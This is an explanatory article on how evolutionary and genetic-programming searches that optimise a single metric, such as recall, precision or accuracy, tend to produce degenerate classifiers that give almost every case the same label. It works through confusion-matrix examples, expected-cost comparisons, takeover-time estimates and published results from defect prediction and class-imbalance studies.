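# Degenerate classifiers from optimising a single metric in evolutionary search

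## Classifiers, their scores and evolutionary search

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, such as fraudulent and legitimate payments or malignant and benign moles. The class to detect is called the positive class, and it is usually the rarer one. Evolutionary search is one way to build such a classifier. A program generates many candidates, gives each a numerical score (its fitness), breeds new candidates from the high scorers and repeats the cycle. If the designer chooses a single classification metric as the score, such as the share of positive cases that a candidate catches, the search can settle on a degenerate classifier, which gives all or nearly all cases the same label, even though a more useful classifier is attainable.

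Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026), in *VendorBench-100*, ran 36 deepfake detectors on the same 100 images, 79 fake and 21 real. Only one detector, which is free to download, caught all 79 fakes and so had perfect sensitivity, but it also labelled 19 of the 21 real images fake. The best detector overall missed one fake and labelled three real images fake, so a ranking by sensitivity alone would place it below a detector that labels nearly everything fake. A rule that always answers "fake" would have tied for first place in that ranking.

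As far as the benchmark records show, none of these detectors came from an evolutionary search. But a search that used sensitivity as its fitness would apply the same ranking to its candidates in every generation and breed from those ranked highest.

### The confusion matrix and the decision threshold

With two true classes and two possible labels, a case can come out in four ways. A positive case that gets the positive label is a true positive (TP), and one that gets the negative label is a false negative (FN), or miss. A negative case with the positive label is a false positive (FP), or false alarm, and one with the negative label is a true negative (TN). The two-by-two table of these counts is the confusion matrix. The common metrics are ratios of its entries:

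- True positive rate (TPR) = TP / (TP + FN), the share of actual positives labelled positive. Sensitivity and recall are other names for it.
- True negative rate (TNR) = TN / (TN + FP), the share of actual negatives labelled negative, or specificity. The false positive rate (FPR) is 1 − TNR.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of positive labels that are correct.
- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all cases.
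- Balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) / 2.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 cases are positive. The prevalence, the share of all cases that are actually positive, is then 5%. Three classifiers label these cases. All-positive labels every case positive, all-negative labels every case negative, and classifier C finds 40 of the 50 positives but wrongly labels 95 negative cases positive.

| Classifier | TP | FN | FP | TN | TPR | TNR | Precision | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
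|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-positive | 50 | 0 | 950 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| All-negative | 0 | 50 | 0 | 950 | 0.00 | 1.00 | undefined | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| C | 40 | 10 | 95 | 855 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.296 | 0.895 | 0.85 |

Of the three classifiers, only C's labels carry any information about the cases. Yet it ranks second on TPR, TNR and accuracy, each time behind a classifier that ignores its input.

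TPR depends only on the positive cases and TNR only on the negative ones, so neither changes when the mix of cases changes. Accuracy does change, because it equals prevalence × TPR + (1 − prevalence) × TNR, an average of the two rates weighted by class size. For C that is 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.895. Precision changes even more. If half the cases were positive and C kept the same TPR and TNR, its precision would rise from 0.296 to 0.889.

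Most classifiers first give each case a number, then label it positive if that number is above a decision threshold. The choice of threshold can matter as much as the quality of the numbers. *REALIS* (2026), a data set for testing detectors of AI-generated images, includes a detector named LASTED that ranks generated images above real ones fairly well. Its AUC, the probability that a random positive case gets a higher number than a random negative one (ties counting half), is 0.81. But its recall at the fixed threshold is only 12%, because nearly all its numbers, for both kinds of image, fall below the threshold.

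A classifier labels every case positive if its threshold is low enough, and every case negative if it is high enough. Nearly every classifier has such a threshold, so a search that can shift it, or shift the outputs relative to it, can reach either of these degenerate classifiers without learning anything about the cases.

### How the search runs

*A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) describes the loop used in genetic programming, the branch of evolutionary search that evolves computer programs. Other branches follow the same order of steps with different components.

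1. Create a population of random candidates.
2. Run every candidate on the training cases and compute its fitness.
3. Select parents, with better candidates more likely to get a place. The usual method in genetic programming is the tournament: draw a few candidates at random and take the fittest of them.
4. Make offspring. Crossover combines parts of two parents, and mutation alters a random part of one.
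5. Return to step 2 with the new generation, and stop when a candidate is good enough or the generations run out. The result is the best candidate found so far.

Many systems add elitism, which copies the fittest candidates unchanged into the next generation. *Evaluating a Novel Neuroevolution and Neural Architecture Search System* (2025) explains that without elitism, a good candidate can be lost because no tournament happened to select it or because crossover and mutation altered it. Elitism preserves whatever scores highest, including a degenerate classifier if one reaches the top.

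A tournament uses only the order of the scores. Poli and colleagues consider this an advantage because one exceptional candidate cannot fill the next generation with its offspring. But a tiny lead in fitness also wins a tournament as surely as a huge one, and the method has no basis for choosing between candidates with equal fitness, however differently they behave.

In genetic programming, candidate classifiers are usually trees, with arithmetic or logical operations at the branching points and input variables or constants at the tips. Crossover replaces a subtree of one parent with a subtree from the other. Cao, Le Khac and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Fitness Functions in Genetic Programming for Classification*, evolved such trees to spot bad credit risks. Each tree computes a number from a customer's attributes, and an output of zero or more means the positive class. Each run evolved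 a population of 500 trees for 1,000 generations, with a tournament size of three, a crossover probability of 0.9 and a mutation probability of 0.1. Each of the 30 runs therefore took roughly half a million fitness evaluations. Cao and colleagues compared the plain sum TPR + TNR with three fitness functions that add to it a term for each class that rewards smaller errors.

Even a very simple tree can be a degenerate classifier in this set-up. The credit attributes were all rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so a tree that only adds two of them can never output a negative number and therefore labels every customer positive. Random initial populations are likely to contain such trees, and the fitness function determines whether they survive.

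Other searches evolve the weights of a neural network, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models with billions of parameters, a size many researchers had thought too large for the method. A third option is to train the classifier with a conventional algorithm and evolve only that algorithm's settings, or hyperparameters. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) lists support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, among the learners that researchers have tuned this way. *Modelling and Recognition of Protein Contact Networks by Multiple Kernel Learning* uses a genetic algorithm to tune a protein classifier. The algorithm runs for at most 100 generations of 100 candidates each, and the top 10% of each generation pass unchanged into the next. Its fitness function also combines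 the two rates, as a rescaled version of TPR + TNR − 1.

The newest systems use a language model for the variation step. According to *EvoMaestro* (2026), they keep the population, parent selection and scoring, but the model rewrites the parent programs with deliberate changes, whereas older operators made random ones. The user still supplies the scoring function, and prediction accuracy is one of the paper's examples. Smarter variation does not correct a badly chosen score, and it may well find the highest-scoring candidates sooner even when they are useless.

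In all of these variants, the fitness function is what Poli and colleagues call the "primary (and often sole) mechanism" for giving the system the problem's requirements. Anything the function leaves out has no effect on selection. This is an established risk for classifiers. *Developing New Fitness Functions in Genetic Programming for Classification With Unbalanced Data* (Bhowan, Johnston and Zhang, 2012) starts from the observation that genetic programming can evolve biased classifiers when one class has only a few training examples.

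### Expected cost as the intended objective

Judging a classifier useless requires a standard other than the score it was evolved to maximise. The natural standard is the harm its errors do to the people who rely on it, and false alarms and misses seldom do equal harm. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning*, point out that the rare class is often the most important, since a missed fraud loses money and a missed rare disease leaves a patient without care. In melanoma screening, a false alarm leads to an unnecessary biopsy, but a miss can be far worse because a delay of three to six months may be enough for the cancer to spread (*From ABCD to AI*). That study tested general-purpose AI models on images of skin lesions, and the most sensitive model caught only 52% of the melanomas.

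Expected cost puts this into one number:

expected cost = missed positives × cost of a miss + false alarms × cost of a false alarm

This is the intended objective, the result that the user wants. TPR, accuracy and the other metrics are proxies, scores that a search optimises in its place. Only the ratio of the two costs affects which classifier has the lowest total cost, so let a false alarm cost 1 and a miss cost *r*. On the 1,000 cases, the total cost is 950 for all-positive whatever *r* is, 50*r* for all-negative, and 10*r* + 95 for C.

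| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | All-positive | All-negative | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | **50** | 105 |
| 10 | 950 | 500 | **195** |
| 100 | **950** | 5,000 | 1,095 |

At a ratio of 10, C has by far the lowest weighted error of the three policies. It ties with all-negative when 10*r* + 95 = 50*r*, at a ratio of 2.375. Below that ratio, labelling everything negative and accepting the 50 misses gives a lower weighted error. C ties with all-positive when 10*r* + 95 = 950. Once a miss counts for more than 85.5 false alarms, flagging all 1,000 cases gives the lowest weighted error.

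The range in which C wins is wide, and for many applications a plausible ratio would fall inside it. But the data don't give the ratio, so somebody has to choose it by judging the consequences. *A comparison of machine learning techniques for survival prediction in breast cancer* shows one way to build that judgement into a search. Its genetic programming runs give a false negative a weight of 0.9 and a false positive a weight of 0.1, so a false negative counts nine times as much.

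A lopsided classifier can be useful. *AEGIS* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for finding security flaws in software whose first stage deliberately flags every plausible anomaly. This stage treats all data from outside the function under inspection as hostile, which produces many false alarms. These do little harm, because later stages check each flag against the surrounding code and discard the unfounded ones. However, the later stages cannot recover a flaw that the first stage misses.

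The opposite imbalance, high specificity with low sensitivity, can be harder to defend. *Comparison of Deep Neural Networks for the Classification of Adventitious Lung Sounds* reports a best network with high specificity but a sensitivity of only 0.412. The paper sensibly argues that a diagnostic tool's value depends on how well its pattern of errors suits the clinical need, then suggests using such a network as a filter to identify healthy patients. That seems optimistic, because a filter that misses 59% of abnormal sounds would classify many sick patients as healthy.

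Even at a cost ratio of 100, the case for all-positive rests only on a comparison with the other two classifiers in the table. Suppose that lowering C's threshold let it catch all 50 positives while still clearing 200 of the 950 negatives. Its cost would then be 750 at any cost ratio, compared with 950 for all-positive. If the search could find a classifier like that, all-positive is degenerate. If the inputs hold no information that could separate even a few of the negatives from the positives, flagging everyone may be the best possible result.

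## True positive rate as fitness

TPR is calculated only from the positive cases, so a classifier that labels every case positive gets the maximum score of 1, the same as a perfect classifier. It does so even though it labels every negative case wrongly. A search that maximises TPR minimises misses and gives no weight to false alarms.

In the example with 1,000 cases, a TPR of 1 requires correct labels for the 50 positives but allows any labels for the 950 negatives, so 2⁹⁵⁰ labellings reach it, and only one of them is fully correct. This count doesn't give the odds of a bad result, because a search doesn't draw labellings at random.

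Under TPR, all-positive is a global maximum of the fitness, because no candidate can have a TPR above 1. It is not a local optimum, which is a candidate that no small change improves although better ones exist further away. The usual remedies for local optima, such as larger populations, more mutation or repeated restarts, would therefore only help the search find all-positive sooner. All-positive is a poor result only by the standard of the intended objective, and it may not be poor even by that standard if the cost ratio is high enough.

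The term "local optimum" can be accurate for other fitness functions. In *Evolutionary Feature Selection for Spiking Neural Network Pattern Classifiers*, Valko, Marques and Castellani (2026) evolved networks whose units communicate by timed pulses. When fitness was the share of correct answers, results were very poor, and they attributed the frequent local optima to networks that respond to every input in the same way. Their benchmark had three equally common species of flower, so a network that always names one species scores one third. Much higher scores are possible with this fitness function, so such a network is a local optimum if no small change improves it.

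### From the first population to the plateau

Constant rules are easy to generate at random. Some random trees, such as the sum of two credit attributes, give every case the same label, and random neural networks often do too. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, passed pictures of cats and dogs through small untrained networks. With ReLU activations and max pooling, a common combination, the share of pictures that a network labelled "dog" was most often either 0% or 100%, whereas with tanh activations and average pooling it was most often 50%.

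These networks have one output per class and choose the class with the larger output. For a given set of random weights, each output varies around its own average from picture to picture. If the two averages are far apart compared with that variation, the network chooses the same class for nearly every picture. A designer who knows about this effect can reduce it by choosing different components.

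Even if only 1% of random candidates label every case positive, a population of 500 has a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of containing at least one. That candidate has a TPR of 1, so it wins every tournament unless it meets another with the same TPR. It beats classifier C from the earlier example, which has a TPR of 0.80, and would also beat a classifier that found 49 of the 50 positives with no false positives.

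The next question is how fast the copies spread. The number of generations that copies of the best candidate need to fill the population is the takeover time, and Goldberg and Deb (1991), in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, estimated it for several selection methods. For tournaments the derivation is short. Let *Q* be the share of candidates below the top fitness. A tournament of *s* candidates picks one of these only if all *s* entrants are below the top, which happens with probability *Q*ˢ. So *Q* becomes *Q*ˢ after one generation, that number to the power *s* after two, and so on. Starting from one top candidate among *n*, the generation in which all places but one hold copies is approximately

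takeover time = (ln *n* + ln ln *n*) / ln *s*

Cao and colleagues' credit-scoring runs had 500 candidates and tournaments of three. For these settings the estimate is (6.21 + 1.83) / 1.10, or about 7.3 generations, in runs that lasted 1,000. The expected number of copies grows as follows:

| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies among 500 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 26 | 75 | 193 | 384 | 494 |

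If the first population already contains five all-positive candidates, takeover needs about six generations.

The formula gives an average and describes selection alone, without crossover or mutation. Without elitism, a single top candidate has about a 5% chance of missing every tournament in the first generation and disappearing. Goldberg and Deb also warn that real genetic algorithms do not reach the global optimum in the time the formula gives, because they must first assemble it from parts. This warning applies less to the all-positive classifier, which does not need to be assembled.

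Crossover may not slow the spread much either. In the credit-scoring set-up, any tree that only adds and multiplies attributes is all-positive. Swapping subtrees between two such trees produces more trees of the same type, so the offspring are all-positive too.

*On Steady-State Evolutionary Algorithms and Selective Pressure* (2021) analyses a search that replaces one candidate at a time on a test problem with two peaks. The best candidate's descendants take over the population unless an equal or better candidate appears on the opposite peak. When fitness is TPR, a classifier that labels everything positive already has the highest possible score, so other candidates can equal it but not beat it.

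Suppose that the population now consists of 499 constant rules and one perfect classifier produced by a lucky mutation. All 500 candidates have a fitness of 1, so they form a plateau on which selection is random. Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, study this situation as genetic drift, in which random choices among equally fit candidates change the number of copies of each, and one line of descent may eventually replace the rest. They measure the strength of the drift by how many generations a population takes to become uniform when every candidate has the same fitness and only selection operates. If one line does replace the rest, it is equally likely to be any of the 500, so the perfect classifier has a 1 in 500 chance of being the one that remains.

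Mutation probably worsens those odds. A constant rule whose outputs are all far above the decision threshold still scores 1 after most small changes. A perfect classifier may have some positives only just above the threshold, and a change that pushes one of them below it lowers the TPR to 0.98, so selection removes more of its offspring. If the program replaces its recorded best candidate only when another scores strictly higher, it will return the first candidate to reach 1, even if the population later contains a perfect classifier.

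### Defect predictors tuned for recall

The most direct evidence comes from software engineering. In *Why is Differential Evolution Better than Grid Search for Tuning Defect Predictors?*, Fu, Nair and Menzies (2016) tuned classifiers that use measurements of source code, such as length and complexity, to predict which modules contain bugs. They tuned the settings of two standard learners, a single decision tree and a random forest (which combines many trees), on 17 data sets from open-source Java projects. Each data set covers three successive releases of a program. The learner trained on the first release, the search scored candidate settings on the second, and the third served as the test.

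Differential evolution, the search method, treats each candidate as a list of settings. To look for a replacement for candidate A, it picks three others, B, C and D. It then makes a new list by computing some of the settings as B + 0.75 × (C − D) and copying the rest from A. If the new list scores better, it replaces A.

When Fu, Nair and Menzies tuned for recall, they could get near 100% recall, but with near 100% false alarms. Minimising false alarms could bring both measures down to near 0%. They concluded that such goals have "trivial, but not useful, solutions" and left them out of their main experiments.

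The report of these runs consists of a few sentences, with no table or breakdown by data set. In *Tuning for Software Analytics*, Fu, Menzies and Shen (2016) describe the same pattern and say they omit the results because of these side effects. Neither paper reports how many of the data sets ended this way, or the exact values described as "near" 100%.

The search also tuned the decision threshold, which defaulted to 0.5, over a range of 0 to 1 for the single tree and 0.01 to 1 for the forest. At a threshold of 0, a tree that counts outputs at or above the threshold as positive labels every module defective, regardless of the tree's quality. Differential evolution can easily reach 0 because the version in Fu, Menzies and Shen moves any setting outside its range to the nearest limit. For example, if B, C and D have thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, the formula gives −0.175, so the new threshold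 becomes 0.

These runs therefore show that a search with access to the threshold can reach the degenerate classifier by changing one number. They don't show that a search over the trees themselves, or over the weights of a network, also reaches it, though the plateau argument gives good reason to expect that.

There is little other published evidence on tuning for recall alone. Several later papers from this line of work cite the problem as a reason to choose another goal, but they do not test recall alone again. *Less is More* (2016) restates the finding and then tunes for recall and false alarms together. Tu and Nair (2018), in *Is One Hyperparameter Optimizer Enough?*, chose precision and a combined score because tuning for a single class leads to high recall and high false alarms. *Better Security Bug Report Classification via Hyperparameter Optimization* (2019) combines recall with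 the true negative rate. Experiments on recall alone may be rare because researchers can work out the useless result beforehand and have little reason to run the search.

One further study used recall as the only goal. In *Is "Better Data" Better Than "Better Data Miners"?*, Agrawal and Menzies (2017) used differential evolution to tune SMOTE, a method that balances training data by adding artificial examples of the rare class and deleting some examples of the common one. Recall rose by about 20%, but they scored each measure only in the run tuned for it, so we don't know how many false alarms came with the extra recall. The search was also less likely to produce a degenerate classifier, because it could change the mix of training cases but could not move the decision threshold directly.

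The closest case in genetic programming is *A comparison of machine learning techniques for survival prediction in breast cancer*, which used a fitness function that weighted misses at 0.9 and false alarms at 0.1. Average misses on the 44 test patients were 4.32, down from 9.82 in runs that weighted all errors equally. Total errors hardly changed, so false alarms must have risen from about 6.6 to 11.7. Roughly half of the patients had died, so a classifier that labelled every patient positive would have made about 22 false alarms. The evolved classifiers were therefore not degenerate, even though the weight on false alarms was small.

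The small weight on false alarms kept the search away from an all-positive classifier, but by the study's own weights such a classifier would have had a lower error on the test patients. The evolved classifiers had an average weighted error of about 5.1 (0.9 × 4.32 + 0.1 × 11.72) on those patients, whereas predicting death for everyone would have given about 2.2. The search computed fitness on the training patients, where its classifiers presumably did better than on new ones.

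### Specificity, precision and the idea of a brake

Fu, Nair and Menzies conclude from the recall runs that tuning in general needs a "brake", meaning competing goals, so that a search cannot push one to an extreme without doing worse on another. TPR has no brake because false alarms do not lower it.

A classifier that labels everything negative reaches the maximum true negative rate (TNR) of 1, and everything about the TPR plateau applies with the labels reversed. Minimising the false positive rate is equivalent to maximising TNR, and it produced the switched-off detectors in the defect study. *Towards the Improvement of Automated Scientific Document Categorization by Deep Learning* (2017) calls the all-positive and all-negative classifiers the trivial acceptor and the trivial rejector.

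A limit on the number of positive labels can stop a search that maximises TPR from labelling every case positive. Suppose that inspectors have time for exactly 100 of the 1,000 cases, so every candidate must flag 100. This rules out the all-positive classifier. TPR is then TP / 50 and precision is TP / 100, so both rank the candidates in the same order. One of the goals that Fu, Nair and Menzies kept is similar, as it measures the recall that inspectors achieve after reading 20% of the code.

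Fu, Nair and Menzies say that precision guards against degenerate classifiers even without such a limit, because its formula involves both defective and non-defective modules. They are right about the all-positive classifier. In the earlier example, flagging everything gives a precision of 0.05, the lowest of any classifier that catches all 50 positives.

Rewarding precision does not stop a classifier from labelling almost every case negative, because precision ignores missed positives. A classifier that flags one actual positive and nothing else has a precision of 1, although its TPR is 0.02. It labels 999 of the 1,000 cases negative, which makes it degenerate for nearly any purpose. The precision of a classifier that labels every case negative is undefined (zero divided by zero), but a program that recorded it as 1 would reward that classifier too.

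*Optimizing Precision for Open-World Website Fingerprinting* (2018) points out that changing a random share of a classifier's positive labels to negative lowers its recall without changing its precision. Classifier C's 135 positive labels include 40 correct ones. If half of the 135 are changed at random, about 20 of the remaining 67 or 68 are correct, so precision stays at about 0.30 while TPR falls from 0.80 to about 0.40.

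A search can do better than dropping labels at random by raising the threshold until only the case with the highest output counts as positive. If that case is an actual positive, precision is 1. A rule that flags a single random case has a 5% chance of being right, so about 25 out of 500 such rules would have perfect precision on the training data by luck. A rule that flags ten random cases has almost no chance of perfect precision. The metric therefore favours candidates that flag very few cases, including ones that have learned nothing.

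The results in Fu, Menzies and Shen from tuning for precision are consistent with this weakness but do not prove it. Four of the 51 tuned learners (three on each of 17 data sets) reached 100% precision on the test release. The paper omits their recall for lack of space, so they may have flagged most of the defective modules or only one. One of the four was a single decision tree on a release of the program Xerces. When the same learner was tuned for the F-measure (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), its F-measure was only 35%. A tree with perfect precision would have beaten that if its recall were above about 21%. So either the precise tree missed at least about 79% of the defects, or the search for a good F-measure failed to find a better tree.

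On the same Xerces release, tuning a random forest for precision lowered its precision from 78% to 27%. About 74% of the modules in that release were defective, so flagging every module would have given a precision of about 74%. In the two earlier releases, on which the search trained and scored its candidates, about 16% and 15% of modules were defective. This large change in defect rate makes it hard to attribute the drop solely to the choice of metric, but a precision score based on a few flagged modules would be especially fragile.

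Low recall can be acceptable. The fingerprinting paper argues that precision matters more than recall to attackers who try to identify the web pages people visit over protected connections, because repeated visits to a page give them several chances. Other users of precision add a safeguard. *Application of Gene Expression Programming in Improving the Event Selection* (2024), a particle-physics study, judges its classifiers by purity, the physicists' term for precision, but evolves some of them on sensitivity and specificity combined. *The False Discovery Rate for Statistical Pattern Recognition* (2009) sets a minimum recall and looks for the highest precision among the classifiers that meet it. With a minimum of 0.8, a candidate in the earlier example would have to find at least 40 of the 50 positives before its precision counted.

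## Accuracy as fitness when one class is rare

When positives are rare, a search that maximises accuracy can end at the all-negative classifier, which makes few errors because there are few positives to miss. This can happen because all-negative has higher accuracy than every other attainable classifier, or because the search never reaches the classifiers that score higher. Maximising accuracy does not favour the all-positive classifier, because accuracy also counts its errors on the many negatives.

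The bias comes from the weights in the formula accuracy = prevalence × TPR + (1 − prevalence) × TNR. Accuracy is the sum of TP / all cases and TN / all cases. The first term equals (TP / positives) × (positives / all cases), which is TPR × prevalence. Similarly, the second equals TNR × (1 − prevalence).

With 50 positives among 1,000 cases, accuracy gives TPR a weight of 0.05 and TNR a weight of 0.95. Raising TPR by ten percentage points adds 0.005 to accuracy, while raising TNR by the same amount adds 0.095, or 19 times as much. *Predicting Extubation Readiness in Extreme Preterm Infants based on Patterns of Breathing* (2018) gives the same derivation and notes that when the classes are split 75 to 25, always predicting the larger one gives a misleading accuracy of 75%.

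The weights depend only on the data set. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) describes accuracy as "strictly tied to the class prevalences" for this reason. If half the 1,000 cases were positive, the accuracy of all-negative would fall from 0.95 to 0.50, while that of classifier C, with its TPR of 0.80 and TNR of 0.90, would fall from 0.895 to 0.85.

### What it takes to beat all-negative

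The all-negative classifier labels 950 of the 1,000 cases correctly. Any other classifier loses one of those for each false positive and gains one for each true positive, so it gets 950 − FP + TP right. It beats all-negative only if it has more true positives than false positives, that is, if its precision is above 0.5. Since there are 19 negatives for every positive, its TPR must be more than 19 times its FPR. C is less accurate than all-negative because its TPR is only eight times its FPR, which gives it 40 true positives and 95 false positives.

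Useful classifiers can fail this test even when the imbalance is mild. Cao and colleagues tested their credit classifiers on German data with 150 bad risks and 350 good ones. The classifier evolved with Bhowan's error-based fitness, which also rewards smaller errors, caught 82% of the bad risks, the most of any method they tried. But it also flagged about 134 good risks as bad, so its accuracy was 0.678, lower than the 0.70 from approving every customer.

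Whether it is a mistake to rank the constant classifier higher, as accuracy does, depends on the costs of the two kinds of error. In *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025) give an example with 20 positives and 80 negatives, in which a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm. Predicting all negatives gives an accuracy of 80%. A second classifier catches 15 of the positives but raises 30 false alarms, for an accuracy of 65%. If a false alarm costs one unit, the first classifier costs 180 units and the second 75. They stress that predicting only the majority class isn't a fault in itself. If both errors cost the same, ranking classifiers by accuracy is the same as ranking them by cost, and the all-negative classifier is the better of the two.

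So if C were the best classifier a search could reach, all-negative would be the global maximum of accuracy, and a more thorough search would only find it more reliably. For any user who considers a miss more than 2.375 times as bad as a false alarm, the problem would be the choice of metric.

### A local optimum

Accuracy can also be a poor fitness measure when all errors matter equally to the user. Suppose that every fraud detector in a population labels all payments legitimate, and a mutation produces a rule that flags payments from new devices. The rule catches 10 of the 50 frauds and wrongly flags 15 legitimate payments, so it makes 55 errors while the other detectors make 50. Further changes could exempt most of those 15 payments and add other signs of fraud, until the rule caught 40 frauds with 20 false alarms and made only 30 errors. But selection on accuracy favours the other detectors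 over the first version of the rule, so the rule may be lost before those changes occur.

| Classifier | TP | FP | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-negative | 0 | 0 | 0.950 | 0.500 |
| First rule | 10 | 15 | 0.945 | 0.592 |
| Later classifier | 40 | 20 | 0.970 | 0.889 |

The later classifier has the highest accuracy of the three, but the search has to pass through the first rule to reach it, and the first rule scores below all-negative. If that rule competes with 499 all-negative classifiers in tournaments of three, drawn with replacement, it wins a tournament only if it is drawn all three times. The chance of that happening even once in 500 tournaments is about four in a million, so in practice the search discards the rule.

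The all-negative classifier is a local optimum here if every small change to it flags at least as many negatives as positives, which won't be true for all data. A change that flags one positive and nothing else raises accuracy to 0.951, so selection keeps it. The search can then add more such changes one by one, although some of the gains will be flukes of the training data. Crossover may also produce a better classifier in one step, and all-negative classifiers do not yet fill the population in the first generations. Many accuracy-driven runs are therefore likely to end with a classifier that catches a few positives but misses most, and only some with the all-negative classifier itself.

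Selecting on balanced accuracy would have kept the first rule. Under that measure, any classifier whose TPR is higher than its FPR beats the all-negative classifier, and the first rule has a TPR of 0.20 and an FPR of 0.016. A search might therefore reach higher accuracy by maximising a different measure, at least early in the run.

### The bias in genetic programming

Patterson and Zhang (2007), in *Fitness Functions in Genetic Programming for Classification with Unbalanced Data*, evolved classifiers on two benchmark and two synthetic data sets. They found that with accuracy as fitness, the system was "strongly biased toward the majority class". They then tried balanced accuracy, which is the average of the two class accuracies, and a version that squares each class's accuracy. Both did substantially better on the rare class.

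Bhowan, Johnston and Zhang (2009), in *Differentiating Between Individual Class Performance in Genetic Programming Fitness*, found the same bias and developed four more fitness functions that score the classes separately. Bhowan and colleagues (2012) extended the work to a range of real-world problems and traced the bias to the larger class's influence on fitness, which is consistent with the weights in the accuracy formula. Conventional training has a related problem. *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (2026) cites work on neural networks in which the common class dominates early updates, so performance on the rare class drops at first.

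*A hybrid approach to the problem of class imbalance*, by Fitzgerald and Ryan, gives the fullest class-by-class results. They ran genetic programming 50 times per method on five data sets, with 500 trees, 60 generations and tournaments of two, and kept a third of each data set for testing. The table gives average TPR and TNR on the test cases, with the rare class as positive. The last column shows results for their own sampling method, proportional individualised random sampling (PIRS).

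| Data set | Rare cases in test set | Accuracy as fitness (TPR / TNR) | Balanced accuracy (TPR / TNR) | Balanced accuracy with PIRS (TPR / TNR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver disorders | 43% | 48% / 88% | 57% / 88% | 62% / 87% |
| Haberman's survival | 26% | 18% / 96% | 54% / 84% | 68% / 79% |
| Yeast | 16% | 42% / 95% | 68% / 85% | 67% / 85% |
| E. coli | 12% | 9% / 96% | 63% / 77% | 91% / 70% |
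| Yeast, rarer class | 1.4% | 55% / 99.8% | 67% / 84% | 71% / 88% |

The shares of rare cases can be calculated from the reported error rates. For Haberman's survival data, the paper lists a share of 36%, which doesn't match its results.

With accuracy as fitness, the E. coli runs came closest to producing a degenerate classifier. On average, their classifiers caught about one of the 13 rare test cases and gave about four false positives. Their mean accuracy was 86%, below the 88% that a classifier would have scored by labelling every case as the common class. They had probably picked out groups of positives that existed only in the training data. An average over 50 runs can't show how many runs produced a classifier that labelled every case negative.

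The bias depends on more than the degree of imbalance. The rarer yeast class makes up 1.5% of its data set, yet accuracy-driven runs caught 55% of its cases with about one false alarm per run. Some of these cases must be easy to separate from the rest, which matters more than prevalence alone for beating the all-negative classifier. On the same data, runs driven by balanced accuracy caught on average less than one more case out of seven, while false alarms rose from about 1 to 78. The accuracy-driven classifiers even had higher balanced accuracy on the test cases, 0.78 against 0.76. With only seven rare test cases, this is weak evidence, but it counts against the paper's conclusion that accuracy was inferior to every other method.

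### Resampling the training cases

Another way to deal with the imbalance is to keep accuracy as the fitness but change the cases used to compute it. Oversampling copies cases of the rare class, and undersampling drops cases of the common one. Gao and colleagues explain that SMOTE creates artificial rare cases by interpolating between a real one and its nearest neighbours in the same class.

Suppose that the training set contains each of the 50 positives 19 times, which makes 950 positives and 950 negatives. Accuracy is then

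(19 × TP + TN) / 1,900 = (TPR + TNR) / 2

which is balanced accuracy. All-negative falls to 0.50, and the first rule from the fraud example beats it. Both Lombardo and colleagues and *Do we need rebalancing strategies?* (2024) derive this equivalence for any class sizes, using weights instead of copies. The weights are also cheaper, because the program runs each candidate on 1,000 cases and not on 1,900.

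Undersampling takes even less computation, because with all 50 positives and 50 randomly chosen negatives, each candidate needs only 100 evaluations. A candidate's expected accuracy is again its balanced accuracy. But the search uses only a small part of the common class. A classifier might wrongly flag a particular group of 19 negatives, for example. A random sample of 50 of the 950 negatives has about a 36% chance of including none of them, and if the search uses that same sample throughout, selection never penalises the mistake.

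A fresh sample in each generation would eventually expose it, but would add some luck to every comparison. That luck may be acceptable. Hunt, Johnston and colleagues (2010), in *Sampling Methods in Genetic Programming for Classification with Unbalanced Data*, found that sampling added no more variation to training performance than already exists between runs. Training on equal numbers from both classes could improve accuracy on the rare class, but Fitzgerald and Ryan report that accuracy on the common class fell and that the method did less well overall than Bhowan's fitness functions. *MOELIGA* (2026), a genetic algorithm that selects input features, reduces the luck by averaging each candidate's balanced accuracy over several random splits of the data.

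PIRS gives every candidate its own sample in every generation. The program picks a random percentage of common cases, between the rare class's share of the data and the common class's share, and fills the rest of the sample with rare cases. In the most lopsided yeast data, a sample can contain from 1.5% to 98.5% common cases. The program draws with replacement and keeps each sample the same size as the original training set, so evaluation takes no more computation than before. Although one candidate may be tested on few of the common cases, the population as a whole is tested on nearly all of them.

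Fitzgerald and Ryan combined PIRS with balanced accuracy and with the Matthews correlation coefficient, another score that uses the whole confusion matrix, but not with plain accuracy. PIRS would probably work badly with plain accuracy, because an all-negative classifier whose sample happened to be 95% negative would score 0.95 and beat C, which would score about 0.85 on an even sample.

Balanced accuracy has the same expected value whatever the class mix, so the gains from PIRS in the table can't come from correcting the class weights. Less overfitting is a more likely explanation. On the E. coli data, balanced accuracy without sampling left a rare-class error of under 1% in training and 37% on the test cases. (The paper's training errors for the two classes don't add up to its overall training accuracy, so the 1% is less certain.) PIRS cut the rare-class test error to 8.5%, but TNR also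 fell, from 77% to 70%. On the other four data sets, balanced accuracy on the test cases rose by four points at most, and on the milder yeast problem it did not rise.

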